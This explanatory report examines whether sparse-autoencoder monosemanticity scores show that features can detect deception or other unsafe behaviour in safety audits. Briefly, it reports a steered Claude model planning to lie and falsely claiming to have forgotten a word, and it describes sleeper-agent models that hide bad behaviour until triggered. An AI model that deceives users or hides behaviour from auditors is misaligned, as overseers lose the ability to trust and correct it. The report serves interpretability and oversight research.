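# Does feature monosemanticity measure what safety auditing needs?

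## What is a monosemantic feature, and what is a safety audit looking for?

A large language model is a neural network that has learned to predict text, and no programmer wrote the rules it follows. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the network is computing from the numbers inside it. Since 2023, many of them have broken those numbers into "features" and checked whether each one is monosemantic, meaning that everything that activates it shares one meaning. Safety auditors, who examine a model for behaviour such as deception or help with weapons, would like to use the same features as tools, but a feature can be monosemantic without being much use in an audit.

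### From neurons to features

A model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, the activations, and later layers compute from what earlier layers left behind. One position in such a list is often called a neuron. Access is no obstacle: researchers can record every neuron, silence it or stimulate it, and try any input they like, as Anthropic's *decomposing language models into understandable components* points out. (Anthropic is the company that makes the Claude models.)

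Single neurons are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

The leading explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated in very small networks. Suppose a network stores each concept as a direction in the space of activations. A space with *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but if *n* is large, it has room for vastly more that are almost at right angles. Using these extra directions causes some interference, since one active concept looks like faint activity in others. If each concept is seldom active, two are rarely active at once, so the interference matters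 little. In one experiment, a network had to store five concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts were often active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When they were rarely active, it stored more than two, with some interference between them. That large models do the same is a hypothesis, but it would explain the neuron above, because each neuron would take part in many directions and its activity would reflect a mix of concepts.

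A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover the directions afterwards. It is a small second network, which researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ into a value for each of many features, and its decoder tries to rebuild $\mathbf{x}$ from those values:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

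Here $\mathbf{w}_i$ and $b_i$ are the encoder's weights and offset for feature $i$, ReLU replaces any negative number with zero, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the feature's direction, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a fixed offset. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used, training minimises this loss, averaged over a large body of text:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\Big[\,\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|\,\Big]$$

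The first term is the reconstruction error. The second charges for every bit of feature activity, and $\lambda$ sets the price.

A toy case shows the trade. Take an activation vector with two numbers, $\mathbf{x} = (3.2,\ 4.1)$, no decoder offset, and three features with directions $\mathbf{d}_1=(1,0)$, $\mathbf{d}_2=(0,1)$ and $\mathbf{d}_3=(0.6,\ 0.8)$, each of length one. If the encoder weights for feature 3 are $(0.6,\ 0.8)$ and its offset is $-0.2$, its activation is $1.92 + 3.28 - 0.2 = 5$. Compare three ways of describing the vector:

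| Active features | Rebuilt vector | Squared error | Total activation | Loss at λ = 0.5 | Loss at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at 3.2, 2 at 4.1 | (3.2, 4.1) | 0 | 7.3 | 3.65 | 0.73 |
| 3 at 5.125, 1 at 0.125 | (3.2, 4.1) | 0 | 5.25 | 2.625 | 0.525 |
| 3 at 5 | (3, 4) | 0.05 | 5 | 2.55 | 0.55 |

With the higher sparsity penalty, the best description uses only feature 3, and the SAE discards the small remainder. With the lower penalty, the best description also includes a small amount of feature 1. The remainder may be noise or a faint signal that somebody cares about, but the loss is the same in either case. The loss also has no term for meaning or danger. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that reconstruction and sparsity are only a proxy for the interpretability they want.

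Researchers who train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) hope to get a set of monosemantic features. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) calls a feature monosemantic if it activates on a single coherent concept instead of several unrelated patterns. The paper stresses that this is a local property, meaning that it describes one feature and doesn't specify what the whole set should look like.

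The best-known example is the Golden Gate Bridge feature that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized Claude model from 2024. They print the texts that activate it most strongly. One writer hopes "to see the Golden Gate Bridge before sunset", another calls a park "right next to the Golden Gate bridge", and in some film dialogue someone answers a question with the bridge's name. The opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article also activates the feature strongly in several other languages.

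The feature also activates, more weakly, on other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum critique, estimates from the published graph that fewer than a tenth of the feature's activations are strong enough to justify its name, and that a typical one counts as irrelevant to the bridge on Anthropic's own rating scale. Templeton and colleagues had already argued that very weak activations mean little and that strong ones affect the model most. That is a fair defence of the name, but it helps an auditor less, because an auditor who wants to use the feature as an alarm has to decide how strong an activation should trigger it.

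### How deception came into it

Safety was part of the motive from the start. Elhage and colleagues wanted to be confident that a model would never "deliberately deceive" or manipulate, and thought that listing all its features would be a large step towards that. They also recognized that any model that represents the world has to represent deception, so the presence of a deception feature does not show that the model will deceive. To judge that, we would need to know which computations the feature takes part in.

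*Towards Monosemanticity* tested the method on a model with a single layer of 512 neurons. Bricken and colleagues focused on an SAE with 4,096 features, and one author scored features and neurons without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the scorer could not even guess what it represented. The median feature scored 12, on a scale where anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable.

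Bricken and colleagues examined a few features more closely, including one for Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which this feature fires and 98% of those on which it fires strongly. They call this property specificity; this report calls it precision. They also checked sensitivity, whether the feature fires when Arabic is present, and found gaps. On five examples of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, the feature did not fire and a different Arabic feature did. They tested specificity more thoroughly because they judged it "more important for ruling out polysemanticity". That was the right choice for their purpose, since a neuron that fires on both Korean and HTTP requests lacks specificity. An auditor who adopts their method will also be giving specificity priority over sensitivity.

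*Scaling Monosemanticity* moved to a commercial model, using SAEs with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features. Templeton and colleagues labelled some of these features secrecy, treacherous turns, and biding time or hiding strength. The texts that most strongly activate the biding-time feature include one about a man who "held his peace for nearly ten years" and another about a character waiting for the moment to take revenge. The texts for treacherous turns include one about a company that brings in advertising once it dominates its market. Each set has a recognisable theme, but the texts are all about people and firms, and none shows a language model hiding anything from its user.

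Adjusting some of these features changed the model's behavior. When Templeton and colleagues held the secrecy feature at five times its highest observed value, Claude's scratchpad contained a plan to lie to the user. In another test, they asked the model to forget a word, which its architecture does not allow, and it claimed to have done so. A feature for internal conflict was active just before the answer. Turning that feature up to twice its maximum made the model reveal the word and admit that it could not forget it. This is good evidence that the features can affect behavior, at least on the prompts tried, but a feature that produces lying when turned up need not be active whenever the model lies.

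Templeton and colleagues distinguish between knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying, and they state that their work "does not show that any features are *actually* useful for safety". They had trouble measuring sensitivity because it is hard to generate an unbiased sample of text about a concept. They also trained the SAEs without any text in the conversational format in which people use Claude.

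On the day Templeton and colleagues' paper appeared, Stephen Casper (2024), in *EIS XIII*, checked it against ten predictions he had published earlier that month. He judged that it had met the first three, which included proofs of concept for finding safety-relevant features, but none of the rest, which included removing a harmful behaviour as well as existing methods could. He objected that picking out striking features and steering with them can show that an SAE has found something, but not whether it would help an engineer with a debugging task more than older tools would. In the discussion below the post, he outlined a fairer test, in which researchers would fix a list of edits to the model before trying to make them with an SAE. Casper did not think the research was misguided, and he and Templeton and colleagues largely agree on the facts. They disagree about how much weight to give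 a collection of plausible examples. Casper's position is stronger on this point, because anyone searching through millions of features will find some that look relevant.

### Two jobs for an audit

"Useful for safety" covers two different tasks: ruling out behaviours that we can name, and catching "unknown unknowns". Elhage and colleagues had already mentioned both.

In detection, the auditor chooses a behaviour in advance, such as helping with a biological weapon or lying about past actions, and needs a signal that fires when the model does it and stays quiet otherwise. One commenter under Casper's post, discussing SAEs, argued that a classifier for malicious behaviour pretty much has to have high sensitivity. The same commenter had found text plainly about dangerous AI among the *weakest* activations of a feature for that subject, so an alarm with a high threshold would probably miss such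 text. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* makes a similar point about the code-error feature. Shutting the model down whenever the feature fires would cause too many false alarms, but raising the threshold would miss real errors.

In discovery, an investigator is looking for behaviour that nobody has named yet. They go through features looking for one that should not be there, or should not be active on this prompt, and form a suspicion to test by other means. A signal that misses most cases can still be useful if it fires once and an investigator notices. The investigator does have to be able to interpret it, so the case for monosemanticity is more obvious here. In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng and colleagues (2025) grant that SAEs may be the weaker tool for acting on concepts that are already known, but argue that they are especially powerful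 for finding unknown ones. For example, Templeton and colleagues remark that they might not have thought to look for the internal-conflict feature.

Both jobs are hard because the behaviours an auditor worries about most leave few examples, in some cases because they are rare. Templeton and colleagues checked which chemical elements, cities, animals and foods had their own feature. They found that a concept became more likely than not to have one when its frequency reached about one over the number of live features (those that ever fire). Their largest SAE had about 12 million live features. By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need an SAE with about a billion. This is unsurprising because the loss is averaged over all the text, so describing something that almost never happens reduces it very little. The model could list every London borough, yet the largest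 SAE had features for only about 60% of them. Several broader features together may still identify a concept that lacks its own, but an auditor then can't detect it by monitoring a single feature.

Other behaviours are hidden. A "sleeper agent" is a model trained to behave well until a trigger appears in its input, so an auditor without the trigger sees only the good behaviour. Still other behaviours are absent from the test data because they will first occur after release. Templeton and colleagues hope that interpretability can help with these, and they have some evidence that it could. Their features responded to images although the SAEs were trained only on text, and a feature for security vulnerabilities fired both on discussion of the subject and on vulnerable code. If that holds generally, a feature learned from stories about deceit might also fire on actual deceit. Templeton and colleagues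 call the evidence very preliminary.

### Counting hits and misses

Detection, at least, has standard performance measures. In a made-up example, an auditor has 10,000 conversations, knows that the model deceives the user in 100 of them, and records when some signal fires.

| | Signal fires | Signal silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Honest | 10 | 9,890 | 9,900 |

Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of true cases on which the signal fires, here 40 of 100, or 40%. Precision is the share of firings that are true cases, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Precision drops if deception is rarer, even when the signal is no worse. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases on which the signal fires, here 10 of 9,900, or about 0.1%. The AUROC is the chance that a random true case scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect.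 Calculating it requires the strength of the signal in every conversation.

Someone who read only the 50 conversations on which this signal fired would not see the 60 deceptive ones it missed. They would find that 40 of the 50 were deceptive and might well call the signal a deception feature.

The usual alternative to a feature is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on labelled examples of the model's raw activations. Templeton and colleagues tried a simple version, taking the difference between the model's activations on the few positive and negative examples they had used to find a feature. They could not interpret the resulting directions from the texts that activated them most strongly, and in most cases the directions were useless for steering. They compared the methods only on interpretability and steering, not on how many true cases each caught, and they left open whether the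 advantage of features would prove compelling in practice.

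## What do monosemanticity scores measure?

An auditor needs a list of the true cases to count hits and misses, and nobody has one for most of the millions of features in a large SAE. Most monosemanticity scores are meant to grade features without such a list. Grading is easy in small artificial networks like those in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), because the experimenters know the true features in advance. They can switch on one true feature at a time and record how each neuron responds. The paper scores each neuron by dividing its largest response by the sum of its positive responses. A neuron that responds at 0.9 to one true feature and at 0.1 to another scores 0.9, and a neuron that responds to only one scores 1.

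Nobody can list the true features of a language model, so later scores use substitutes for them. Activation-only scores measure how similar the inputs that activate a feature are. Label-based scores use concept labels that people have given the inputs, so these scores already measure some discriminability. Auto-interpretability scores rely on a written description of the feature and fall somewhere between the two. The distinction matters for an audit because an activation-only score cannot drop when a feature fails to activate on a true case.

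### Similarity among activating inputs

The MonoSemanticity score (MS) applies to models that process images. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, compute it from a large and varied set of images, the feature's activation on each one, and a separate image model that turns each image into a vector, called an embedding. They take the cosine similarity $s_{nm}$ between the embeddings of every pair of images, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. They also rescale the feature's activations to run from 0 to 1, written $\tilde a_n$ for image $n$. Then

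$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m \, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m}$$

The monosemanticity score (MS) is the average similarity between pairs of images, with more weight on pairs in which both images activate the feature strongly. Suppose a feature activates at 1.0 and 0.5 on two photographs of koalas whose similarity is 0.8, and doesn't activate on a third koala photograph. The first pair has a weight of 0.5, every pair that includes the third photograph has a weight of zero, and MS is 0.8. MS would still be 0.8 if there were a thousand more koala photographs that didn't activate the feature.

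MS matches human judgements of coherence quite well. Pach and colleagues showed people two sets of images, each from a different neuron, and asked which set was more monosemantic. Across 1,000 such questions, the majority answer agreed with MS 82.8% of the time. Agreement was close to chance, at 56.6%, when the two neurons' MS scores differed by less than 0.1, and rose to 100% when they differed by more than 0.8.

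SAE features also score far higher on MS than ordinary neurons. Pach and colleagues tested layers of CLIP, a model that links images with text. The best original neuron scored 0.01, while the best SAE feature scored at least 0.57, even when the SAE had no more features than the layer had neurons. Some of that gap follows from the formula. A neuron that is active on nearly every image gives all pairs a similar weight, so its score falls to the average similarity of the whole image set. A feature that fires on just two images scores close to 1 if those images are nearly identical.

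MS also depends on the embedding model. Some models' embeddings crowd together in one direction (anisotropy), which makes unrelated images score as similar. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) reports an average similarity between pairs of images of 0.52 in CLIP, 0.33 in BLIP2 (another image-text model) and 0.07 in DINOv3 (an image-only model). A feature that fired on images at random would therefore have an MS of around 0.52 with CLIP and around 0.07 with DINOv3. The paper's MS results were also highest with CLIP and lowest with DINOv3. Pach and colleagues used a single embedding model, DINOv2, for their main comparisons, so the problem mostly affects comparisons between papers that use different embedding models.

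For language models there is a more basic gap. Pach and colleagues tested MS on images only and left text for future work.

Filus and Pokuciński propose an alternative that needs no embedding model, the Tversky score, named after the psychologist whose theory of similarity they borrow. They describe each input by the set of SAE features active on it, where a feature counts as active if it exceeds its own average activation in the training data. The similarity between two inputs with feature sets $A$ and $B$ is

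$$T(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cap B| + \alpha\,|A \setminus B| + \beta\,|B \setminus A|}$$

The numerator counts the features that the two inputs share, and the other two terms count the features found in only one input. Filus and Pokuciński set $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 1, which turns the formula into the Jaccard index, the number of shared features divided by the number found in either input. A feature's score is the average similarity over pairs of inputs that activate it.

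The score is easy to compute by hand. Take a coherent feature for harbours and a mixed feature, X, that fires on boats and on a violin. Each is active on three images:

| Feature | Image | Active SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Harbour | 1 | harbour, boat, water, rope |
| Harbour | 2 | harbour, boat, water, gull |
| Harbour | 3 | harbour, boat, water, rope, gull |
| X | 4 | X, boat, water, rope |
| X | 5 | X, boat, water, gull |
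| X | 6 | X, violin, wood, hand |

Images 1 and 2 share three features out of five, which gives 3/5 = 0.6. Images 1 and 3 share four out of five, as do images 2 and 3, so each of those pairs gives 0.8. The harbour feature's score is (0.6 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3 = 0.73. For the mixed feature, images 4 and 5 give 3/5 = 0.6, but image 6 shares only X itself with either of them, which gives 1/7 = 0.14 twice. The average is 0.30. (Real scores are much lower than these. The average over one of Filus and Pokuciński's SAEs was 0.084.)

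A feature that fires on every lie a model tells, and on nothing else, can still score below the mixed feature. Suppose one lie is about an invoice, another about a failed software test and another about a train timetable. If four features are active on each lie and the lie feature is the only one they share, every pair gives 1/7, so the lie feature scores 0.14. The Tversky score depends on how stable a feature's context is, as well as its meaning, and deception doesn't occur in regular surroundings. Concepts in natural images tend to, and Filus and Pokuciński recommend the score especially for those images. Their example is a feature for bird wings, which often occurs with beaks and feathers.

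### Predicting activations from a description

Auto-interpretability is the usual method for language models. One language model reads texts on which a feature fires and writes a short description of what they have in common. Another uses that description to predict where the feature will fire in further texts. The score measures how good those predictions are.

In simulation, the second model predicts how strongly the feature activates at each token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. OpenAI researchers introduced this method for neurons in 2023. It takes a lot of compute, and *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced yes-or-no versions that take less. In detection, the judge predicts whether the feature fires anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage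 are marked, and the judge predicts whether those tokens activate the feature. A description that gets the word right but the context wrong can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

Paulo and colleagues point out that detection measures both the precision and the recall of the description, because the test includes passages on which the feature doesn't fire. The test treats the feature's firing as the truth and scores the description against it, but an auditor needs the precision and sensitivity of the feature itself. These can be read from the same test, since the description's recall is the feature's precision and the description's precision is the feature's sensitivity. In principle, then, a detection test can pick up passages that fit the description but on which the feature doesn't fire, though in practice it rarely contains any.

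The signal from the earlier example fired on 50 of 10,000 conversations, 40 of them deceptive, and missed another 60 deceptive ones. Suppose its description is "the model deceives the user" and the judge always recognises deception. The test uses all 50 conversations on which the signal fired and 50 drawn at random from the other 9,950. The judge agrees with the signal on 40 of the first 50. The random 50 will contain 0.3 missed deceptions on average, so the judge agrees on about 49.7 of them, and the score is 89.7%. A signal with the same firings that missed no deception would score 90%, so missing 60% of the deceptive conversations lowers the score by only 0.3 percentage points.

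Some test sets don't even include passages where the feature fires. Zhang and Wang describe a feature that fires on two unrelated subjects, Socrates and Los Angeles, but on only about 0.01% of tokens. If researchers validate a description on 100 random tokens, there is a 99% chance that the feature fires on none of them. A description that mentions only Socrates then appears perfect, as would any other, because "does not fire" is always the right answer. Pipelines that deliberately include activating passages, as Paulo and colleagues' does, avoid this problem but still include few of the missed cases.

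DAME (Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation), which Zhang and Wang introduce in the same paper, instead sorts inputs into low, middle and high groups according to the feature's own activations. Each question presents one input from each group, in no given order, so it always includes a strong activation, however rare the feature is. A language model has to rank the three inputs using only the feature's description. The feature's score is the share of questions on which the model ranks all three correctly, so guessing gives one in six, or about 17%.

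Ranking also catches errors that yes-or-no tests cannot. Zhang and Wang made 80 synthetic features and gave each a correct description and one that swapped the feature's high and middle activations. DAME scored the correct description higher for all 80 features, simulation with activations in fixed bins did so for 67, and the yes-or-no scores did so for at most 22, because the swap doesn't change where the feature fires. An auditor choosing an alarm threshold would benefit from knowing what strong activations mean. But DAME still scores descriptions against the feature's own activations, so a lie that doesn't activate the feature can appear only as a low-activation example, if it appears at all.

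Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, test features without describing them. They argue that a feature is interpretable if a person can tell activating from non-activating examples, even if no one can put the difference into words. Their test presents four passages that activate the feature and one intruder that does not. When they took the test themselves on 105 features, they found the intruder 64% of the time, against 20% for guessing, and 78% of the time when the passages came from the strongest activations. A language model's scores for the same features correlated with theirs at 0.83. Omitting the description removes one source of error, and the test suits an investigator who is browsing features for something odd. Like MS, however, it will seldom reveal missed cases, because the intruder is a passage that activated some other feature.

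### Scores that start from labelled concepts

*Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* (Härle, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) presents the Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS), which is computed by starting with a concept and finding the feature that best represents it. This requires prompts that people have labelled as containing the concept or not. A decision tree, which classifies prompts through a sequence of tests, learns to separate the two groups using SAE features. The feature used in the first test is the best single detector of the concept, and its accuracy is $\mathrm{acc}_0$.

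Two further quantities measure how isolated the concept is. For local disentanglement, Härle and colleagues remove the best feature, train a new tree and record the accuracy of the next best, $\mathrm{acc}_1$. For global disentanglement, they let the tree use more and more features and record how much the accuracy improves, where $\mathrm{cum}_i$ is the accuracy at step $i$ of $n$:

$$\mathrm{FMS}_{\text{local}} = 2(\mathrm{acc}_0 - \mathrm{acc}_1), \qquad \mathrm{FMS}_{\text{global}} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\mathrm{cum}_i - \mathrm{acc}_0)$$

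$$\mathrm{FMS} = \mathrm{acc}_0 \times \frac{\mathrm{FMS}_{\text{local}} + \mathrm{FMS}_{\text{global}}}{2}$$

Their worked example uses an SAE for the language model Llama 3. The best feature has an accuracy of 0.75 and the next best has 0.70, which gives a local term of 0.10. The global term is 0.79. The result is 0.34, although the rounded figures here give 0.33.

The first factor is close to what a detection audit needs, because every missed case lowers it. But false alarms lower it too, and the score doesn't separate the two. On evenly balanced data, a feature would have an accuracy of 0.75 if it caught half the true cases with no false alarms, or if it caught all of them but also fired on half of the harmless ones.

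The other factors can give a lower score to the feature that would be more useful to an auditor. Suppose that one concept has a feature with an accuracy of 0.98 and a near-duplicate with 0.97, while another has a feature with an accuracy of 0.85 and no other feature better than chance. If adding more features helps neither, the first scores 0.98 × (0.02 + 1)/2 = 0.50 and the second scores 0.85 × (0.70 + 1)/2 = 0.72. Härle and colleagues have a good reason to penalize duplicates, since they want each concept in one place so that they can adjust it there, but a duplicate does no harm to an auditor who only wants to detect the concept.

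Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compare whole distributions of activations. Their inputs carry labels for $k$ concepts, such as the topics of news articles. For each feature they estimate the distribution of its activation within each concept, $f_1$ to $f_k$, and the average of those distributions, $M$. With $H$ for entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, the separability score is

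$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

The score is a normalised Jensen-Shannon distance. It is 0 when the feature behaves identically on every concept and 1 when its activation distributions for different concepts do not overlap. A feature that fires weakly on sport and strongly on business can score well, even though it fires on both. On a set of encyclopedia entries in 14 classes, the neurons of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, had an average score of 0.405. The average was 0.621 for an SAE with about 16,000 features and 0.680 for one with about 65,000.

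Fereidouni and colleagues set $D$ to 1 whenever all of a feature's activations belong to a single concept. If we treat the deception signal from the earlier example as either on or off, with deceptive and honest as the two concepts, its $D$ is about 0.48, because it fires on 40% of deceptive cases and 0.1% of honest ones. Without the ten false alarms, its $D$ would be 1 under this rule, even though it would still miss 60 deceptive cases. SAE features fire rarely, so they probably meet this condition more often than neurons do, and the rule may account for part of their advantage.

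| Score | Needs | Computes | Effect of a missed true case |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonoSemanticity | Activations, an embedding model | Weighted similarity of activating images | None |
| Tversky | Activations | Overlap between the sets of features active on each input | None |
| Simulation, detection, fuzzing | Activations, language models | Accuracy of predictions from a description | Small, if the test happens to include it |
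| DAME | Activations, language models | Share of low-middle-high rankings predicted correctly | Small, if the test happens to include it |
| Feature Monosemanticity | Activations, concept labels | Best feature's accuracy, adjusted for isolation | Lowers the score |
| Jensen-Shannon separability | Activations, concept labels | Distance between activation distributions | Usually lowers it; none if the feature fires on one concept only |

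Each family of scores therefore has a different problem in an audit. A feature with a high MonoSemanticity or Tversky score can have any level of sensitivity, including a very low one. The two label-based scores do reflect detection, but only on examples that somebody has already collected for a named concept, so an auditor cannot use them to look for a behaviour that nobody suspects.

### From single features to whole SAEs

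Researchers usually report a single score for an SAE, averaged over all the features they sample. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) explain how this can mislead. They imagine an SAE in which most features each represent one pair of adjacent words, while a small number of uninterpretable features do the reconstruction. Such an SAE might have 98,000 word-pair features that each fire once in 100,000 tokens and score 1, and 2,000 uninterpretable features that each fire on half of all tokens and score 0. Its average score would be 0.98, but on a typical token about 1,000 uninterpretable features would be active and only about one word-pair feature.

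Their remedy is to weight each feature's score $s_i$ by how often it fires, $p_i$:

$$\bar{s} = \frac{\sum_i p_i s_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

For the imaginary SAE this gives about 0.001. On real SAEs, Smith and colleagues found that weighted averages mostly fell as more features were active at once, while plain averages showed no clear pattern.

Zhang and Wang found a related effect with DAME. They define a feature's dominance as its average share of the total activation on an input, and they divided each SAE's features into quarters by dominance. Across more than 600 SAEs, the most dominant quarter averaged 61.8% correct rankings and the rest averaged 64.1%. The dominant quarter scored lower in 65.2% of the SAEs. The gap was largest, at five to six points, in two popular designs that cap the number of active features. In two of the seven designs, the dominant features did slightly better than the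 rest. The average gap of 2.3 points is small, but the lower scores belong to the features that any explanation of the model will mention most.

Weighting scores by frequency or dominance makes sense for explaining a model's ordinary behaviour, but it doesn't help an auditor concerned with rare behaviour. A deception feature that fires once in a million tokens has almost no effect on a weighted average and very little on an unweighted one, so the auditor needs that feature's own score.

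Scores for individual features are noisy. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) rescored the same features, about 250 per experiment, after changing one part of the auto-interpretability pipeline at a time. They calculated what share of the variation in scores came from stable differences between features, where 0.75 counts as good. When they changed only the random draw of example passages, the share was roughly zero for simulation, at most 0.18 for detection and at most 0.35 for fuzzing. For simulation and detection, the top ten features under one draw overlapped with the top ten under another about as much as expected by chance. Fuzzing scores were also sensitive to paraphrasing the feature's description, while simulation and detection scores stayed fairly stable. SAE design accounted for at most 11% of the variance in any score.

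Some of this instability is harmless. A feature that scores well on general web text and badly on computer code may be about something that code doesn't contain. That explanation doesn't apply when the score changes between samples of the same text. More examples per feature would presumably help, but anyone who ranks candidate features by a single run and keeps the top few is choosing largely by luck. Averages are much steadier. Across four bodies of text, the mean detection score for one model stayed between 0.655 and 0.688.

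### Scores on random networks

If a high average score shows that an SAE has found what a model learned, an SAE trained on a model that has learned nothing should score badly. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia, a family of openly released language models. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread, trained SAEs on the resulting activations, and scored 100 features from each SAE, mainly by fuzzing. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. Scores were close to chance in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, so the test can produce low scores.

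Random and trained networks do not always score alike. Random networks scored relatively low among the smaller Pythia models, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that auto-interpretability separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. Van der Ben and colleagues also trust fuzzing less than the other methods, although Heap and colleagues compared averages, which are steadier, and obtained similar curves with detection.

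The random networks' features tend to fire on a single token or a handful of them, which explains much of the result. This stays true in later layers, whereas the trained model's features become less tied to particular tokens. An SAE can find these single-token features because even a random network gives each word its own consistent pattern of activity. A feature that fires only on the word "return" is monosemantic, so a high score for it is accurate. But the score isn't evidence that the feature reflects something the model inferred, such as whether the user is being misled.

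Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In one version they fixed the features' directions at random values, in another they kept the directions close to their random starting points, and in a third they fixed the encoder weights that determine which inputs activate each feature. These partly randomised SAEs scored 0.87 on auto-interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. On sparse probing, which tests how well a few features can classify labelled text, they scored 0.69 against 0.72. The parts that were free to learn could still adapt to a trained model, so the features may well have picked up real patterns. But the scores barely depend on whether the SAE has learned its directions, which are what it is supposed to discover.

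The same researchers built artificial data from 3,200 known features, with frequencies that varied as widely as those in real models. Three of the four SAE designs they tried recovered only 7–9% of the true features while accounting for about 71% of the variance in the data. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent, which fits the frequency rule that Templeton and colleagues found.

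Labels do not automatically solve the problem. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares trained SAEs with an untrained one and with plain random activations on two sets of annotated images. Averaged over all features, neither MS nor FMS clearly separated the trained SAEs from both alternatives. Only the paper's own scores for matching features to annotated concepts, and one called TAPAScore, did so. The paper acknowledges that MS and FMS were not meant for grading a whole SAE.

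A study of satellite data suggests why random baselines do so well. Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, counted how many of 20 groups of concepts, such as water or cropland, each feature could tell apart from everything else. The original dimensions of one satellite model each matched a median of 12 groups, while 88% of its SAE features matched at most one. An SAE with fixed random directions showed the same pattern, and Benson and colleagues attribute the apparent gain in monosemanticity to sparsity, because a feature that seldom fires has few chances to match several concepts. Most of the trained SAE's features matched no group.

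## Why can a consistent feature be a poor detector?

Within-feature consistency depends only on the inputs that activate a feature, while detection depends on the other inputs too. Let $F$ be the set of responses on which a feature fires and $T$ the set of true cases, say the responses in which a model deceives its user. The argument needs two premises:

1. A score computed only from activating inputs depends on the responses in $F$ and how strongly each activates the feature, and on nothing else.
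2. Sensitivity is $|F \cap T| / |T|$, so every true case outside $F$ lowers it.

If we add more true cases on which the feature doesn't fire, $F$ doesn't change, so the score stays the same. But sensitivity falls, and with enough added cases it approaches zero. A feature can therefore have a perfect score and very low sensitivity, so the score can't show that a feature detects anything reliably. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, use the example of a feature for harmful requests. Its activating examples may all be harmful requests, but we can't learn from them whether it fires on all harmful requests.

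Consistent features might still tend to be sensitive in practice. If they do, a consistency score would be useful evidence of sensitivity, though not a guarantee. Whether they do is an empirical question, and some consistent features miss most of the cases they seem to be for.

It helps to see exactly which piece of information is missing. Bayes' rule connects sensitivity to precision:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{precision} \times \text{firing rate}}{\text{base rate}}$$

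An auditor can estimate a feature's precision by reading some of the inputs that activate it, and can get its firing rate by counting activations. Neither gives the base rate, which is how common the behaviour is. A short program can measure the base rate of Arabic script, but for deception a person or another model has to judge a representative sample of responses, including those on which the feature does not activate.

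### Two features and one reviewer

Suppose a model gives 1,000,000 responses and deceives the user in 100 of them. Feature A fires on 10 responses, all deceptive. Feature B fires on 95 deceptive responses and on 905 harmless ones that have little in common.

| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive responses caught | 10 | 95 |
| Deceptive responses missed | 90 | 5 |
| False alarms | 0 | 905 |
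| Precision | 100% | 9.5% |
| Sensitivity | 10% | 95% |
| False positive rate | 0% | 0.09% |
| AUROC | 0.55 | about 0.97 |

(For a signal that is either on or off, the AUROC is one half of 1 + sensitivity − false positive rate, because ties count as half.)

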